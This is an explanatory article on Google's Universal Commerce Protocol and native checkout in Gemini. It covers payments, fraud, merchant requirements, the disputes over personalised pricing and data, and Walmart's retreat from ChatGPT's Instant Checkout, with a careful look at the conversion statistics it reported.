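"Requires_escalation" covers orders that Google can't complete by itself. In one example from the specification, a shop reports three problems with an order: the phone number is in the wrong format, the customer has not picked a delivery time, and the shop wants an extra check because the order is worth more than $500. Google should first correct the phone number itself. It then has to send the customer to the shop's website, because this shop's connection to Google has no way to collect a delivery time. Ideally, the link to the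 website keeps the order as it was.

Shoppers therefore cannot always complete a native checkout on Google's screen. If a furniture shop had the same $500 rule, somebody could choose a sofa in Gemini, press "Buy" and still finish the purchase on the shop's website. How often this happens depends on each shop's rules and on how much of its own checkout it has rebuilt for Google.

### What the AI is allowed to do

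Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, an AI model may add products to an order and select a delivery address. It must then hand over to a "trusted and deterministic" screen, meaning one run by ordinary software that always responds in the same way to the same input. The customer reviews and places the order there. The shop's part of the process must also be deterministic, so a shop cannot use a chatbot to generate its prices.

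The model cannot spend money by itself. If a customer asks for two lamps and the model selects ten, the review page will show the wrong quantity and total. The customer can still miss the mistake, particularly once they are used to confirming purchases quickly.

The protocol makes an exception for AI agents that buy things without a person at the screen. An extension links these purchases to the Agent Payments Protocol, another Google standard, which provides cryptographic proof that the customer authorised them. As Google describes native checkout to shoppers, they press "Pay with GPay" for each purchase, so the exception does not apply.

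### After the order

Once the shop has taken payment, it marks the session as completed, after which neither side can change it. The shop gives Google an order number and a link to the order's page on the shop's website. It also has to email the customer a confirmation.

Google doesn't handle the parcels, so it relies on the shop for delivery updates. When an order's status changes, for example when the lamp leaves the warehouse, the shop's computers automatically send Google a message called a webhook. This means Google doesn't have to keep checking every order with every shop.

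If Google tries to place an order and gets no reply, it cannot tell whether the shop received the request. Each request in the flower-shop demonstration therefore includes a unique key. If Google resends the request with the same key, the shop can recognise it as a repeat and avoid selling the customer a second bouquet.

### Why share a standard at all

The main argument for a shared standard is that it reduces the number of connections engineers have to build. If 50 AI assistants each connect separately to 50 shops, engineers have to build 2,500 connections, the figure PPC Land gives. With a common standard, each assistant and each shop needs only one implementation, for a total of 100. Adding another shop would then take one new implementation instead of 50 new connections.

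In general, *a* assistants and *s* shops need *a* × *s* separate connections, or *a* + *s* implementations of a standard. The saving is large when both numbers are large, but disappears when either is very small. With one assistant and five shops, for example, a standard requires six implementations in place of five connections. In February 2026, Google had two products of its own and two retailers, which was much closer to this case than to the one with 2,500 connections. For Etsy and Wayfair, most of the benefit depended on other assistants adopting the standard later.

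The figure of 100 also assumes that a shop's one implementation will work everywhere without changes. Amazon's guide for Alexa+, its own AI assistant, suggests that this is nearly true. Amazon told developers that they could reuse their checkout logic and the structure of their profile with other assistants that support the protocol, but would have to replace the payment section because it was specific to Amazon. That is much less work than building a new connection, but a shop still has to make the change and test it each time. A shop that also wanted to sell through ChatGPT had to support the separate standard from OpenAI and Stripe.

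### Who charges the card

Besides Google and the shop, a payment involves the shop's payment processor, which passes card payments to the banks. The Universal Commerce Protocol deals with this by separating the "instrument", such as a particular Visa card, from the "payment handler", the rules for collecting and processing it. The protocol's *Payment Handler Guide* (2026) requires whoever designs a handler to specify who takes part, what each participant must set up beforehand and how the payment runs.

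Google Pay is one such handler. A payment through it goes like this:

1. The shop states in its profile that it accepts Google Pay. It lists the card networks it takes, the processor it uses and its account with that processor.
2. The shopper confirms the purchase with a card saved in Google Wallet. Google Pay turns the card details into a token, an encrypted piece of data that the shop's processor can use to take the payment.
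3. Google sends the token to the shop, with the billing address and the last four digits of the card.
4. The shop passes the token to its processor, which charges the card and reports whether the payment went through.
5. The shop confirms the order to Google, and Google shows the confirmation to the shopper.

The payment processor ACI Worldwide (2026) tells its customers that Google Pay provides the encrypted token, while ACI processes the payment and returns the result. Another processor, Checkout.com, describes the same arrangement in *Accept a payment via Google AI* and adds that the shop's server reports the processed payment to Google before Google shows an order confirmation.

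The shop charges the card through its own processor. Google supplies the means to charge it but does not collect the shopper's money and pass it on. The phrase "Gemini makes the purchase for you" in Google's guide for shoppers makes this slightly less clear. The shopper's card statement should show the shop's name, as it would after a purchase on the shop's own website.

In March 2026, the feature used what Google calls funding primary account numbers, which are the real numbers of the cards people have saved in Google Wallet rather than the substitute numbers phones often use for contactless payments. The shop normally receives only the token, not the card number. The protocol's designers say that shops can therefore accept cards this way without having to comply with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Google's settings reference shows that a shop can also receive the payment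 data directly instead of through a processor, in which case it would presumably have to protect the card data itself.

A stolen token is also much less useful to a thief than a stolen card number. Braintree, a payment processor owned by PayPal, allows each token to be used only once and cancels it after three hours if unused, according to PayPal's *Universal Commerce Protocol integration*. A thief who copied a token from a shop's records after the sale couldn't use it again.

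### Fraud, tax and refunds

Fraud is harder for a shop to detect in native checkout than on its own website. Online shops often look at how a visitor behaved before paying, such as whether they browsed for a while or went straight to the most expensive item, but in native checkout the buyer never visits the shop's site. Google therefore sends the shop the buyer's IP address with the payment, along with the results of checks on the billing address and the card's security code, and whether the buyer went through an extra identity check. Google tells shops to use these signals in their own fraud detection.

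Google therefore leaves the shop to decide whether to accept a suspicious order. The shop will usually bear the loss from fraud too, because it is the merchant even when the thief completes the purchase inside Gemini. When a cardholder disputes an online payment they did not make, the cardholder's bank normally takes the money back from the merchant, unless it confirmed the buyer's identity at the time of the payment.

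The shop also calculates the tax, first from the ZIP code and then from the full address, and Google displays it on its checkout page. This suits large retailers, which already have software for the many sales tax rates in the United States. It also means Google does not need to know, for example, whether a state taxes clothing.

The retailer sends refunds to the buyer's card by the same route the payment took. A retailer that sells through native checkout has nearly all the duties it would have in an ordinary online sale.

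### What a shop had to do in March 2026

Google published a help page for merchants on 2 March, almost three weeks after the launch, according to PPC Land. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Help Document On Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Checkout* (2026) reported it the next day and credited search advertising writer Hana Kobzová with finding it. The page was already slightly out of date, since its text still read that merchants "may see this checkout experience soon" in AI Mode and Gemini.

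The programme covered only products for sale in the United States. Shops had to have a Merchant Center account and submit a form expressing interest.

The shop also had to mark each product it wanted to sell this way using native_commerce, a field in the product file it uploads, like those for price and colour. Without it, a listing had no "Buy" button. Google confirms in its later developer guide that the setting is off by default, so a retailer could start with a few hundred dependable products.

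The shop's payment processor had to accept Google Pay tokens, as many processors already did. The shop did not need a Google Pay button on its own website.

Under Google's developer guide, a shop also had to publish a profile, build the connections through which Google opens, changes and completes a checkout session, and send Google updates on its orders. Its return policy had to state the cost of a return and the time limit, and link to the full terms. If a shop used different codes for the same product, such as a lamp, in its Merchant Center file and its checkout system, it had to tell Google how the codes corresponded. Otherwise, Google might request the wrong item.

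Google then had to approve the shop's work before the button could appear. Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol*, which advertises the same standard, promises "No integration meetings required." That may be true of the protocol, which anybody can use, but selling in Gemini meant joining Google's waiting list. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out onboarding guide for Universal Commerce Protocol*, from April, put the technical work first, followed by the form and the wait for approval. A small retailer would hesitate to pay engineers before knowing whether Google would approve it.

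Some merchants could instead ask for embedded checkout, which puts the shop's own checkout page in a frame inside Google's window. The shopper stays on Google while the shop controls what they see. Google reserved it for "specific, approved merchants", mainly those with unusual branding or a complicated checkout. Google did not name Walmart as a user, but the protocol could accommodate Walmart's January plan through this option.

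### Products without a "Buy" button

Even an approved shop could not sell everything through native checkout. Google's developer guide has a long list of excluded products:

- anything with repeated or delayed payments, such as subscriptions and purchases that the shop requires customers to pay for in instalments
- personalised products, such as engraved or monogrammed items
- used and refurbished goods, and final-sale items that the customer cannot return
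- pre-orders
- products that come with an extra contract or service, such as a warranty or installation
- products that need freight or other special delivery
- gift orders that hide the price from the recipient
- age-restricted products such as alcohol and tobacco, as well as weapons, medicines and adult content
- most services, rentals and virtual goods.

Most of these would require the shop to ask the customer a question that Google's checkout page has no place for, such as which initials to engrave or when somebody will be home to receive a sofa. Others, such as used goods and final-sale items, are more likely to end in a dispute.

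The list is a poor fit for the first two retailers, Etsy and Wayfair. Many Etsy sellers make things to order, and the site's vintage goods are used. Wayfair sells a lot of furniture, some of it too large for ordinary parcel delivery. If the rules in February were similar, much of both companies' ranges had no "Buy" button, including some products people go to them for. For example, a shopper could have bought a plain silver ring from an Etsy seller in AI Mode, but would have had to visit Etsy to get the same ring with a name on it.

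## Disputes over prices, upselling and shopping data

The first public objection to native checkout came on 11 January, a month before anyone could use it. Lindsay Owens, who runs the consumer economics think tank Groundwork Collaborative, wrote on X that Google was planning "personalized upselling", by which she meant it would study people's chats to "overcharge" them. In further posts collected by PPC Land, she argued that Google could combine search history, chatbot conversations and retailers' records into "the ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze". Surveillance pricing means using personal data to set the price each customer sees.

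Owens was reading UCP's *Roadmap*, the protocol's public plan for future work. It includes a feature for "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context" but doesn't define "user context". The phrase could cover only the product a shopper is viewing, such as a suitcase, or also personal details they have told Gemini, such as a honeymoon and a pay rise.

Senator Elizabeth Warren reposted the criticism and accused Google of helping retailers "trick you into spending more money". Google replied on X on 12 January that the pricing claims were inaccurate. It said it prohibited merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites, and that upselling was "a standard way for retailers to show additional premium product options", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Mode Checkout Can't Raise Prices*.

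Owens wrongly named Lowe's, Michael's and Reebok as participants in the native checkout pilot. Google had announced them as users of Business Agent, the chatbot that speaks for a retailer in Search. She was also describing possible future features. Steven Liss, who runs advertisements in AI search, told her that suggesting add-ons suits shoppers better than advertising a rival to the product the AI has just recommended. She replied that the "proposed eventual capabilities" seemed to go further than that. In May 2026 the upselling feature was still on the list of upcoming work, which carried a note that it was not a commitment to deliver anything.

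### Discounts, upsells and higher prices

Much of the argument came from people using "personalized" for practices that affect a shopper's wallet in quite different ways.

| Practice | Example | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty discount | A "new member" price on a Monos suitcase | Pichai promoted it in January; the protocol's own loyalty features were still to come in May |
| Upsell | A more expensive suitcase, or packing cubes to go with it | Google defended it as normal retail practice; the protocol's feature was also still to come in May |
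| Sponsored discount | 20% off a rug, shown in AI Mode | Google announced a pilot in January |
| Higher price for one person | The same suitcase for $20 more, because the shopper seems keen | Google denied that this could happen, citing its rules for merchants |

A shopper who accepts an upsell spends more but also gets more, and pays the same price as anyone else, so "overcharge" fits only the last row. Google denied only that anyone would pay extra. It did not rule out lower personal prices, and Pichai had told retailers that they could give returning customers "special offers based on past purchases".

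Personal discounts can produce the same prices as personal surcharges. Suppose a shop wants to charge keen customers $100 for a suitcase and hesitant ones $80. It could list the suitcase at $80 and charge keen customers $20 more, which Google forbids, or list it at $100 and give hesitant customers a $20 discount, which Google allows.

Competition makes the second method risky for the shop. Gemini compares prices from many sellers, so a suitcase listed at $100 looks expensive next to a similar one at $85, and the shop may never get the chance to offer its discount. Competition protects shoppers less when a product has only one seller.

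Google's promise also compares the price on Google with the price on the retailer's site, which is not much help if the site charges each visitor a different price. Google's *Checkout requirements and best practices* partly closes this gap by requiring the price a merchant submits to Google to stay the same through checkout, unless a promotion lowers it. A shop that submitted a price of $80 and then charged one person $100 would be breaking this rule. The requirements mostly concern checkout on retailers' own websites, but native checkout uses the same product data.

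Under the same rules, a shop may not add products or services at checkout that increase the total. It can suggest packing cubes, for example, but it can't add them to the order itself.

Google has to enforce these rules because the technology doesn't prevent a shop from charging a higher price. As the flower-shop demonstration showed, the shop sends the price afresh for each purchase, and it could send a different one to a customer it recognises. Google has experience enforcing accurate prices. Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal has covered this enforcement for years, including policies against charging more at checkout than the listing shows.

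Critics also noticed the words "dynamic pricing" in the technical article by Handa and Gupta, but the phrase is poor evidence of a plan for personalized prices. It normally means that a price changes with demand or stock, as air fares do, and everybody who looks at the same moment can see the same price. An assistant has to keep up with these changes or it will show outdated prices.

Neither Owens nor Warren identified a shopper who had paid more because of native checkout. They couldn't have done so in January, because nobody had bought anything through it yet.

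### Direct Offers

Direct Offers, the sponsored discounts, are the part of the January announcement in which Google helps decide who gets a lower price. A retailer creates an offer, such as 20% off, in its Google ad campaign settings, and Google's AI decides when the offer is relevant enough to show. In AI Mode, the shopper sees it labeled "Sponsored deal".

Srinivasan gave the example of someone who hosts many dinner parties and asks for a stylish rug that is easy to clean. She wrote that Google already picks out suitable rugs, but people often buy only if they are "getting a great deal". A rug seller can therefore add a discount at that point. The first participants included Rugs USA, the pet shop chain Petco, the luggage brand Samsonite, e.l.f. Cosmetics and some Shopify merchants. Google started with discounts and planned to add bundles and free shipping.

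Google said that merchants could not use Direct Offers to raise prices. This is convincing, since a retailer has no reason to advertise a surcharge, but shoppers could still pay different prices for the same product. If two people bought the same $400 rug and only one saw a 20% discount, the other would pay $80 more without knowing about the offer.

Srinivasan described the offers as being for "shoppers who are ready to buy" but did not explain how the AI recognises them. A shopper who writes "I love this one, but it's a bit over my budget" has given a fairly clear signal. If the system responds to it, hesitant shoppers will get better prices than enthusiastic ones, much as they do when haggling at a market, though shoppers using the AI may not realise they are haggling.

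The label shows that the deal is an advertisement, but shoppers can't tell from it why they got the offer or whether most other people got it too.

### Warren's letter

Warren (2026) formally put her objections to Google in a letter to Pichai on 3 February, eight days before native checkout opened. She asked 12 questions and requested answers by 17 February. She wanted to know what data Google and the retailers would share with each other, and whether Google would combine Gemini conversations with data from Search, Gmail and Maps. She also asked whether "user context" included a person's location, health, finances or private messages, whether anyone would see individual prices, and how shoppers could opt out of upsells.

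In her tenth question, she asked whether Google's contracts required retailers to charge the same price on their own sites as on Google. Google's answer on X had left this open, because a ban on higher prices on Google still allows a retailer to charge less there or to vary the prices on its own site.

Warren was less careful elsewhere in the letter. She wrote that Google had "admitted" it would use sensitive data, such as health or financial information, to push shoppers towards premium products. She cited Google's post of 12 January, but in the statements that PPC Land and Search Engine Journal quoted from it, Google didn't mention health or finances. It said only that upselling shows people premium options and that the choice is theirs.

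She also wrote that, according to the protocol's documents, the ability to choose which retailer data an assistant receives "should be hidden in the consent screen shown to the user". The description of what should be hidden is her paraphrase. The quoted words could also be part of an instruction to designers to show one general permission instead of a long list of technical ones. That would give shoppers less choice than a detailed list would, but it isn't the same as hiding the choice from them.

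Warren's most speculative worry was that retailers' AI agents, each optimising for profit, might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the companies, which economists call tacit collusion. Native checkout seems an unlikely place for this, because the messages pass between Google and one shop at a time, and the protocol requires ordinary, predictable software for the shop's side of checkout. Retailers can already see each other's prices on the open web, so any collusion between their pricing software would hardly depend on native checkout.

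Google does not appear to have published a reply to the letter. PPC Land noted that the help page Google released for merchants on 2 March did not directly address the pricing concerns.

In August 2026, Republicans and Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised personalised pricing at a hearing on AI and surveillance pricing. Later that month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a draft policy. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency had no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, but businesses might be breaking the law if they failed to tell customers how their data affected a price. In *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'*, Novak (2026) pointed out that the Trump administration had stopped an earlier FTC study of the subject in 2025.

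Neither the hearing nor the draft was about Google, and the best-known case involved Instacart, a grocery delivery company criticized in 2025 for charging some customers nearly 25% more than others for the same item. But the draft could affect Google's partners. Ferguson spoke of using personal data "to set a price", which seems to include discounts based on past purchases as well as surcharges. A retailer making the kind of offer Pichai described might then have to explain it to the customer.

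Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, called for a ban on using individual data to personalise prices, rather than disclosure alone. It said shoppers would need to know whether their price was above or below the normal one, and shouldn't have to read detailed notices for every item. A complete ban might also prohibit some discounts that shoppers like, depending on how lawmakers wrote it.

### What Google and the shop learn from a purchase

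When a shopper buys a lamp through native checkout, Google has the order details, plus loyalty information if the shopper has linked a store account. It also has the conversation before the purchase, including which lamps the shopper turned down and why.

The shop gets the order, contact and payment details, which are enough to recognise the customer next time. It can't tell from those details that the buyer first considered three lamps from Target or was furnishing a new flat. PPC Land wrote in January that Google had not fully disclosed how much data about shoppers' behaviour it would exchange with the retailers.

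Google can also learn about sales on merchants' own websites if the merchants choose to report them. It uses the reports to show merchants how their products perform in unpaid listings. On its help page about this data, Google says it also uses the reports to optimise shopping searches and to improve "Google products and services". The last phrase is broad enough to include training AI models, but it does not establish that Google uses the reports for that purpose.

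Under Google's merchant rules, retailers should ask only for the information an order requires, must not sell customers' contact details, and need consent before using personal information in advertisements.

### Purchases and advertising

Google's statements about advertising have become less absolute. In 2024, Google promised never to sell anyone's Google Pay "transaction history" or let the rest of the company use it "for targeting ads". A newer Google Wallet help page describes settings that let users control how Google uses their "payments info and activity". These uses can include personalising content across Google, measuring advertising and showing "ads that are more personalized". Google was gradually introducing the settings in the United States and four other countries.

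Most shoppers would not see a difference between "transaction history" and "payments info and activity", though Google may. Since native checkout runs on Google Pay and Google Wallet, the newer settings probably apply to it. Anyone who relied on the old promise may want to check their settings.

Google's payments privacy notice also lists reasons for sharing payment information outside the company, such as completing a transaction or preventing fraud. Under the notice, Google may tell a merchant whose site or app someone visits whether that person has a Google payments profile they could use there. Users can turn this off.

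Google made a bigger change on 16 October 2026, when it added an exception to its privacy policy, which had said that it did not personalise advertisements using content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. The exception, which *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) quotes beside the old text, applies when users "choose to make data from these services available" to other Google services that have personalised advertisements. AI Mode is one of those other services, according to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

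The exception concerns Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini and Google Search use information from a person's other Google apps. Someone who connects Gmail might ask for restaurants near their hotel, and Search would find the hotel in the booking email. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos data for ads*, stressed that Google does not scan everybody's email for advertising and says it won't give advertisers a person's name or email address without permission. Ghedin worried that Google urges people to try its AI features so often that they may connect an app without thinking about advertisements.

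This could matter more for shopping than native checkout does. Online shops email receipts, so a connected Gmail account may contain records of years of purchases, including those from Amazon and other shops that don't use Google's checkout. Direct Offers are advertisements in AI Mode, so under the new wording Google could use old receipts from a connected Gmail account when deciding whether to show someone a discount. Google has not said that it does this, but Warren's question about whether "user context" might include email looks more reasonable after October than it did in February.

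Users can disconnect Gmail and Photos in their Google account's personalisation settings, or turn off personalised recommendations completely. Sood warned that information Google has already saved in a person's search history may remain there after they disconnect the app or even delete the original email.

### Whose customer?

Retailers had a different worry, that they would fill the orders while Google collected the data about their customers. Pichai answered that the retailer stays the merchant of record, "allowing them to own and shape the customer relationship".

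The merchant of record is responsible for the sale, but the customer may not go back to that retailer for their next purchase. If someone buys a Wayfair lamp in Gemini and likes it, Wayfair has their email address and can write to them, but they may well return to Gemini for a rug, and Gemini may then suggest one from Target.

Retailers also earn money by selling advertising space on their websites to the brands they stock. PPC Land pointed out that this business would have to adapt if people completed their purchases inside an AI assistant. With fewer visits to its website, a retailer could keep every sale and still lose advertising income. The same article said Amazon blocks other companies' AI agents to protect its advertising.

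The AI education company DeepLearning.AI argued in *Shopping Protocols for AI Agents* that although the protocol is open, its adoption by merchants "clearly benefits Google and other aggregators" (companies that gather many sellers' products in one place). It noted that Google had tried to attract shoppers with Google Shopping, with limited success. But it also expected merchants to gain from impulse purchases and shoppers to find it easier to buy what a chatbot recommends.

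Long before Gemini, people who searched for a lamp on Google saw its results before any shop's website, and retailers paid for a good place in them. Native checkout removes the visit to the shop's own website before payment. Google presents this as an advantage on its help page for merchants.

A retailer can protect its position with a sign-in step like Target's, which identifies the member who is buying. Small shops are less able to do this, because few people want an account with a store they have just discovered through Gemini. Those shops may also have the least to lose, because many of these customers would never have found them without Gemini.

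Even loyalty schemes may become less useful to retailers once Google can read them. In May, Google announced Universal Cart, which holds products from several retailers. It said the cart would take into account a shopper's loyalty information, card benefits and merchant offers "so it can help you choose", Mass Market Retailers reported. This should save shoppers money, but retailers offer loyalty cards to bring people back without their checking every other shop first, and Google's cart would do that checking for them.

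## Walmart's change of course in March 2026

Walmart joined Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying things in ChatGPT, in November 2025, about three months before Google opened native checkout. It stopped using the feature in March 2026, reporting a conversion rate a third as high as when shoppers clicked through to its own website. Walmart then put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and planned to do the same in Gemini.

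### Buying one thing at a time

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) described a process much like the one Google later chose. A shopper could ask ChatGPT for running shoes under $100, tap "Buy" on a result, and confirm the address and payment without leaving the chat. The merchant charged the card, shipped the order and paid OpenAI a small fee. Each purchase could contain only one item, though OpenAI said it would add carts next.

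OpenAI promised that the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered, among other things, whether a merchant offered Instant Checkout. A large retailer therefore had some reason to join even if it doubted people would use the button.

Walmart (2025) announced its partnership with OpenAI on 14 October. The deal was supposed to let people buy "nearly everything" at Walmart through ChatGPT, according to TribLive, but Walmart started with about 200,000 products. That is slightly more than one of its largest stores holds, and about 0.04% of the almost half a billion items on its online marketplace.

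Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of AI and product design, told investors on 4 March that the two best sellers were vitamin and protein supplements (Walmart's transcript, *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026*, 2026). He guessed that many of these sales began with a question about GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. ChatGPT would have mentioned that people taking them need more protein, which Walmart sells. In Walmart's own app, people mostly search for bananas, bread, milk and eggs.

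Walmart liked this part of the experiment, but problems arose when customers had to pay. Danker thought the ChatGPT sales added to Walmart's usual grocery orders, and ChatGPT was bringing in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, according to PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next*.

### "Three times lower"

Danker gave the conversion figure to WIRED, which published it on 18 March. PPC Land and Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* both reported that conversion rates were three times lower for products that people could buy inside ChatGPT than for those that required a click through to Walmart's website. Goodwin's report for Search Engine Land, *Walmart*, restated this as one-third the rate, which must be what Danker meant.

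The figure spread quickly because few large retailers had released any hard results about selling in a chatbot. But it is a single ratio, and Walmart did not publish the two rates behind it, which could have been 3% and 1%, or 0.3% and 0.1%. It also didn't publish the number of shoppers or orders.

MarTech's *Walmart says ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than its own website* concluded that moving checkout into ChatGPT "reduced conversion rates by about 66%". The arithmetic is correct, but "reduced" implies that the checkout caused the drop. Walmart compared two different sets of products. To show causation, it would have had to offer the same products both ways and randomly assign shoppers to the button or the link.

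A difference in products can create a large gap by itself. The table below shows an example with invented numbers, in which Walmart sells only vitamins, which people often buy on the spot, and televisions, which they rarely buy that way. Most of the products with a link to Walmart's site are vitamins, and most of those with a "Buy" button in ChatGPT are televisions.

| Invented example | Vitamin buyers | Television buyers | All buyers | Conversion rate |
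|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to Walmart's site | 225 of 3,000 | 15 of 1,000 | 240 of 4,000 | 6% |
| Checkout in ChatGPT, just as good | 75 of 1,000 | 45 of 3,000 | 120 of 4,000 | 3% |
| Checkout in ChatGPT, a third worse | 50 of 1,000 | 30 of 3,000 | 80 of 4,000 | 2% |

In the second row, the checkout has no effect on sales. Vitamins sell at 7.5% and televisions at 1.5%, exactly as on Walmart's site, but the overall rate is half the site's because so many of these shoppers were looking at televisions. In the third row, checkout in ChatGPT loses a third of the sales of each product. The overall rate is then three times lower than the site's, as in Danker's figure, although the checkout itself reduced sales by a third, not two-thirds.

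If Walmart instead picked 200,000 products that sell easily, the ratio understates the harm the checkout did.

The shoppers may also have differed. Someone who asks about the side effects of a weight-loss drug is less ready to buy than someone who asks for a phone charger. If ChatGPT showed the "Buy" button more often to people who were only looking for information, its conversion rate would be lower for reasons unrelated to payment.

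The conversion rates also depend on whom Walmart counted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people see a product with a link, 100 click and 3 buy. The conversion rate is 3% of those who clicked, but only 0.3% of those who saw the product. If another 1,000 people see a product with a "Buy" button and 10 buy, the rate is 1%. Walmart could truthfully report that the button converted at a third of the rate of the link, even though the button led to more than three times as many purchases. Goodwin compares purchases inside ChatGPT with cases where "users clicked through", so Walmart may have calculated the rates this way.

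Walmart could see all of its own numbers, though, and Danker still called the experience "unsatisfying". He would probably not have said that if the button had been selling three times as much. Instant Checkout most likely did lose sales, but outsiders can't work out how many.

Other evidence points the same way but isn't much stronger. According to PPC Land, Meta had moved merchants on Facebook and Instagram back to checkout on their own websites by August 2025. In a March 2026 survey, adults in the US, UK and Canada who regularly used AI answer engines said buying inside them was what they did least, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. But OpenAI had launched Instant Checkout only for US users, so many of these people may have rarely bought this way simply because they couldn't.

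Microsoft had claimed the opposite about its own chatbot, Copilot, saying that shopping journeys involving it led to 53% more purchases within 30 minutes. Microsoft's comparison has the same weakness as Walmart's, because people who consult a chatbot about a product may already be keener to buy it.

### Five boxes

Danker said the result was poor because people don't shop at Walmart one item at a time. They add peanut butter to the cart on the app one day and aluminium foil the next, then a birthday present on the website the evening before they pay. Instant Checkout charged for a single product separately from the rest of the cart. Danker said shoppers feared that "they're going to receive five boxes" when they wanted one.

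Delivery charges made this worse. According to PPC Land, the products that did well in ChatGPT tended to be expensive enough to avoid extra shipping or small-basket fees. A $6 bottle of vitamins looks like a poor deal if delivery costs another $6, but adding it to a weekly grocery order may cost nothing extra.

Selling single items also meant that Walmart couldn't suggest products that went with them. Danker gave the example of a customer who buys a television without the HDMI cable needed to connect it. The customer discovers the problem at home, and Walmart has missed the sale of a cable.

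This account is believable and fits the one-item limit that OpenAI had announced, but the conversion figure doesn't test it. PPC Land suggested instead that shoppers trusted an unfamiliar payment screen less than Walmart's own. To separate the two explanations, Walmart would have needed a version of Instant Checkout with a cart that could hold several items. A recovery in sales would have shown that the boxes were to blame, and otherwise a lack of trust would be the better guess.

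Walmart also had commercial reasons to want its own checkout back. On 4 March, two weeks before WIRED published the figure, Danker told investors that native checkout was "the most rudimentary version" of shopping in a chatbot and "a very temporary moment in time". He used "native checkout" for any purchase completed on the chatbot's own screen, including OpenAI's. He said customers could buy Walmart's products this way "literally without ever visiting Walmart".

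A customer who never visits Walmart doesn't see the products that brands pay Walmart to promote. Walmart's advertising business brought in $6.4 billion worldwide in its 2026 financial year. Danker told the investors that advertisers pay Walmart to generate sales, which it does by choosing which products people see and in what order. With Instant Checkout, ChatGPT made those choices.

Walmart had also planned in January to build its own shopping experience in Gemini, before it spoke publicly about poor results in ChatGPT. The weak conversion rate probably sped up a change that Walmart already wanted.

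### Sparky inside ChatGPT

OpenAI was backing away from Instant Checkout at the same time. Early in March, a company spokesperson said the feature "is moving to Apps", according to Retail Insight Network's *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*. Retailers run these apps inside ChatGPT.

On 24 March, OpenAI wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that Instant Checkout was less flexible than it had wanted. Merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. The post did not mention Walmart's conversion figure. OpenAI did not withdraw Instant Checkout entirely; its documentation still offered the feature to approved partners, as TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* noted.

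Walmart's replacement launched in ChatGPT on web browsers the same day, with iPhone and Android versions to follow. Shoppers could link their Walmart accounts, use their memberships and pay through Walmart. Payments Dive confirmed that Sparky powered it.

Danker had told the investors that ChatGPT would answer the shopper's question and decide whether to show products, and whose. If the shopper tapped one that Walmart sells, Walmart's assistant, Sparky, would open in a window inside ChatGPT and take over. The shopper would log in, giving Sparky access to their purchase history and whatever they had put in their Walmart cart that week.

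If the product is a tub of protein powder, for example, Sparky can add it to the groceries already in the shopper's cart so that everything goes into one order, apply member prices and delivery fees, and suggest related products. Sparky chooses which products to suggest and in what order, and Walmart can still earn advertising money from them. The shopper can pay there and then, or leave the powder in the cart and pay in the Walmart app the next day.

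The last option makes conversion harder to measure. If a shopper finds the protein powder in ChatGPT on Monday and pays in the app on Tuesday, a count of purchases made inside ChatGPT won't include the sale. A fair comparison with Instant Checkout would have to count such sales.

Simeon Gutman, the Morgan Stanley analyst who interviewed Danker, asked whether ChatGPT was still coming between Walmart and its customers. Danker answered that the arrangement gave people a more unified shopping trip. This is true once Sparky has opened, but before that ChatGPT can show the shopper a Target product instead. Danker expected Walmart to appear often because of its range, prices, delivery speed and reputation, which should all matter to a chatbot company that wants users to return. Walmart can do little, however, if ChatGPT shows other retailers' products instead.

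The transcript is unclear about when Sparky launched in ChatGPT. Danker said that Walmart had "recently launched Sparky inside of ChatGPT" and that people were buying vitamins and protein supplements there. A few minutes later, he said that shoppers were still seeing native checkout and would get Sparky within a month. OpenAI's post gives the launch date as 24 March, so those products must have been sold through Instant Checkout.

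Sparky was not clearly a better assistant than ChatGPT. Danker acknowledged to WIRED that it was slow and gave weak answers so often that some customers dismissed it. But it has a narrower purpose. Danker told the investors that ChatGPT and Gemini tend to prolong conversations by offering to make a graph or a PDF, whereas people come to Sparky to buy something.

Walmart also had encouraging numbers for Sparky, whose users were spending about 35% more per order than other customers, according to David Guggina, by then head of Walmart US. By November 2026, Walmart was reporting baskets 40% larger, according to *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026). These figures need the same caution as the one about ChatGPT. Someone planning a birthday party has more reason to ask Sparky for help than someone who is out of milk, and would have spent more anyway.

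### Did Sparky reach Gemini?

Danker told WIRED that an integration similar to the one in ChatGPT would come to Gemini in April. This design fits Walmart's January plan for Gemini.

It is unclear whether Sparky launched in Gemini on time, or what it could do there. For the ChatGPT version, OpenAI gave the launch date, the devices and the main features, but no similar announcement from Walmart or Google has turned up for Gemini. In a statement about its AI agents, Walmart wrote that it had "announced integrations with ChatGPT and Gemini", without distinguishing the ChatGPT integration, which was certainly running, from the Gemini one, which may not have been. Google's guide for shoppers refers only to "eligible merchants". Sparky may well have launched quietly in Gemini, but there is no confirmed date.

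PPC Land's article on the ChatGPT result is little help because it again treats the January announcement as a launch, which makes Sparky's planned arrival in April look like an upgrade to something that already worked.

### Gap goes the other way

On 24 March, the day Sparky launched in ChatGPT, Gap Inc., which owns Gap, Old Navy, Banana Republic and Athleta, announced that it would use Google's checkout and that customers "will be able to purchase" its products in AI Mode and the Gemini app (Gap Inc., 2026).

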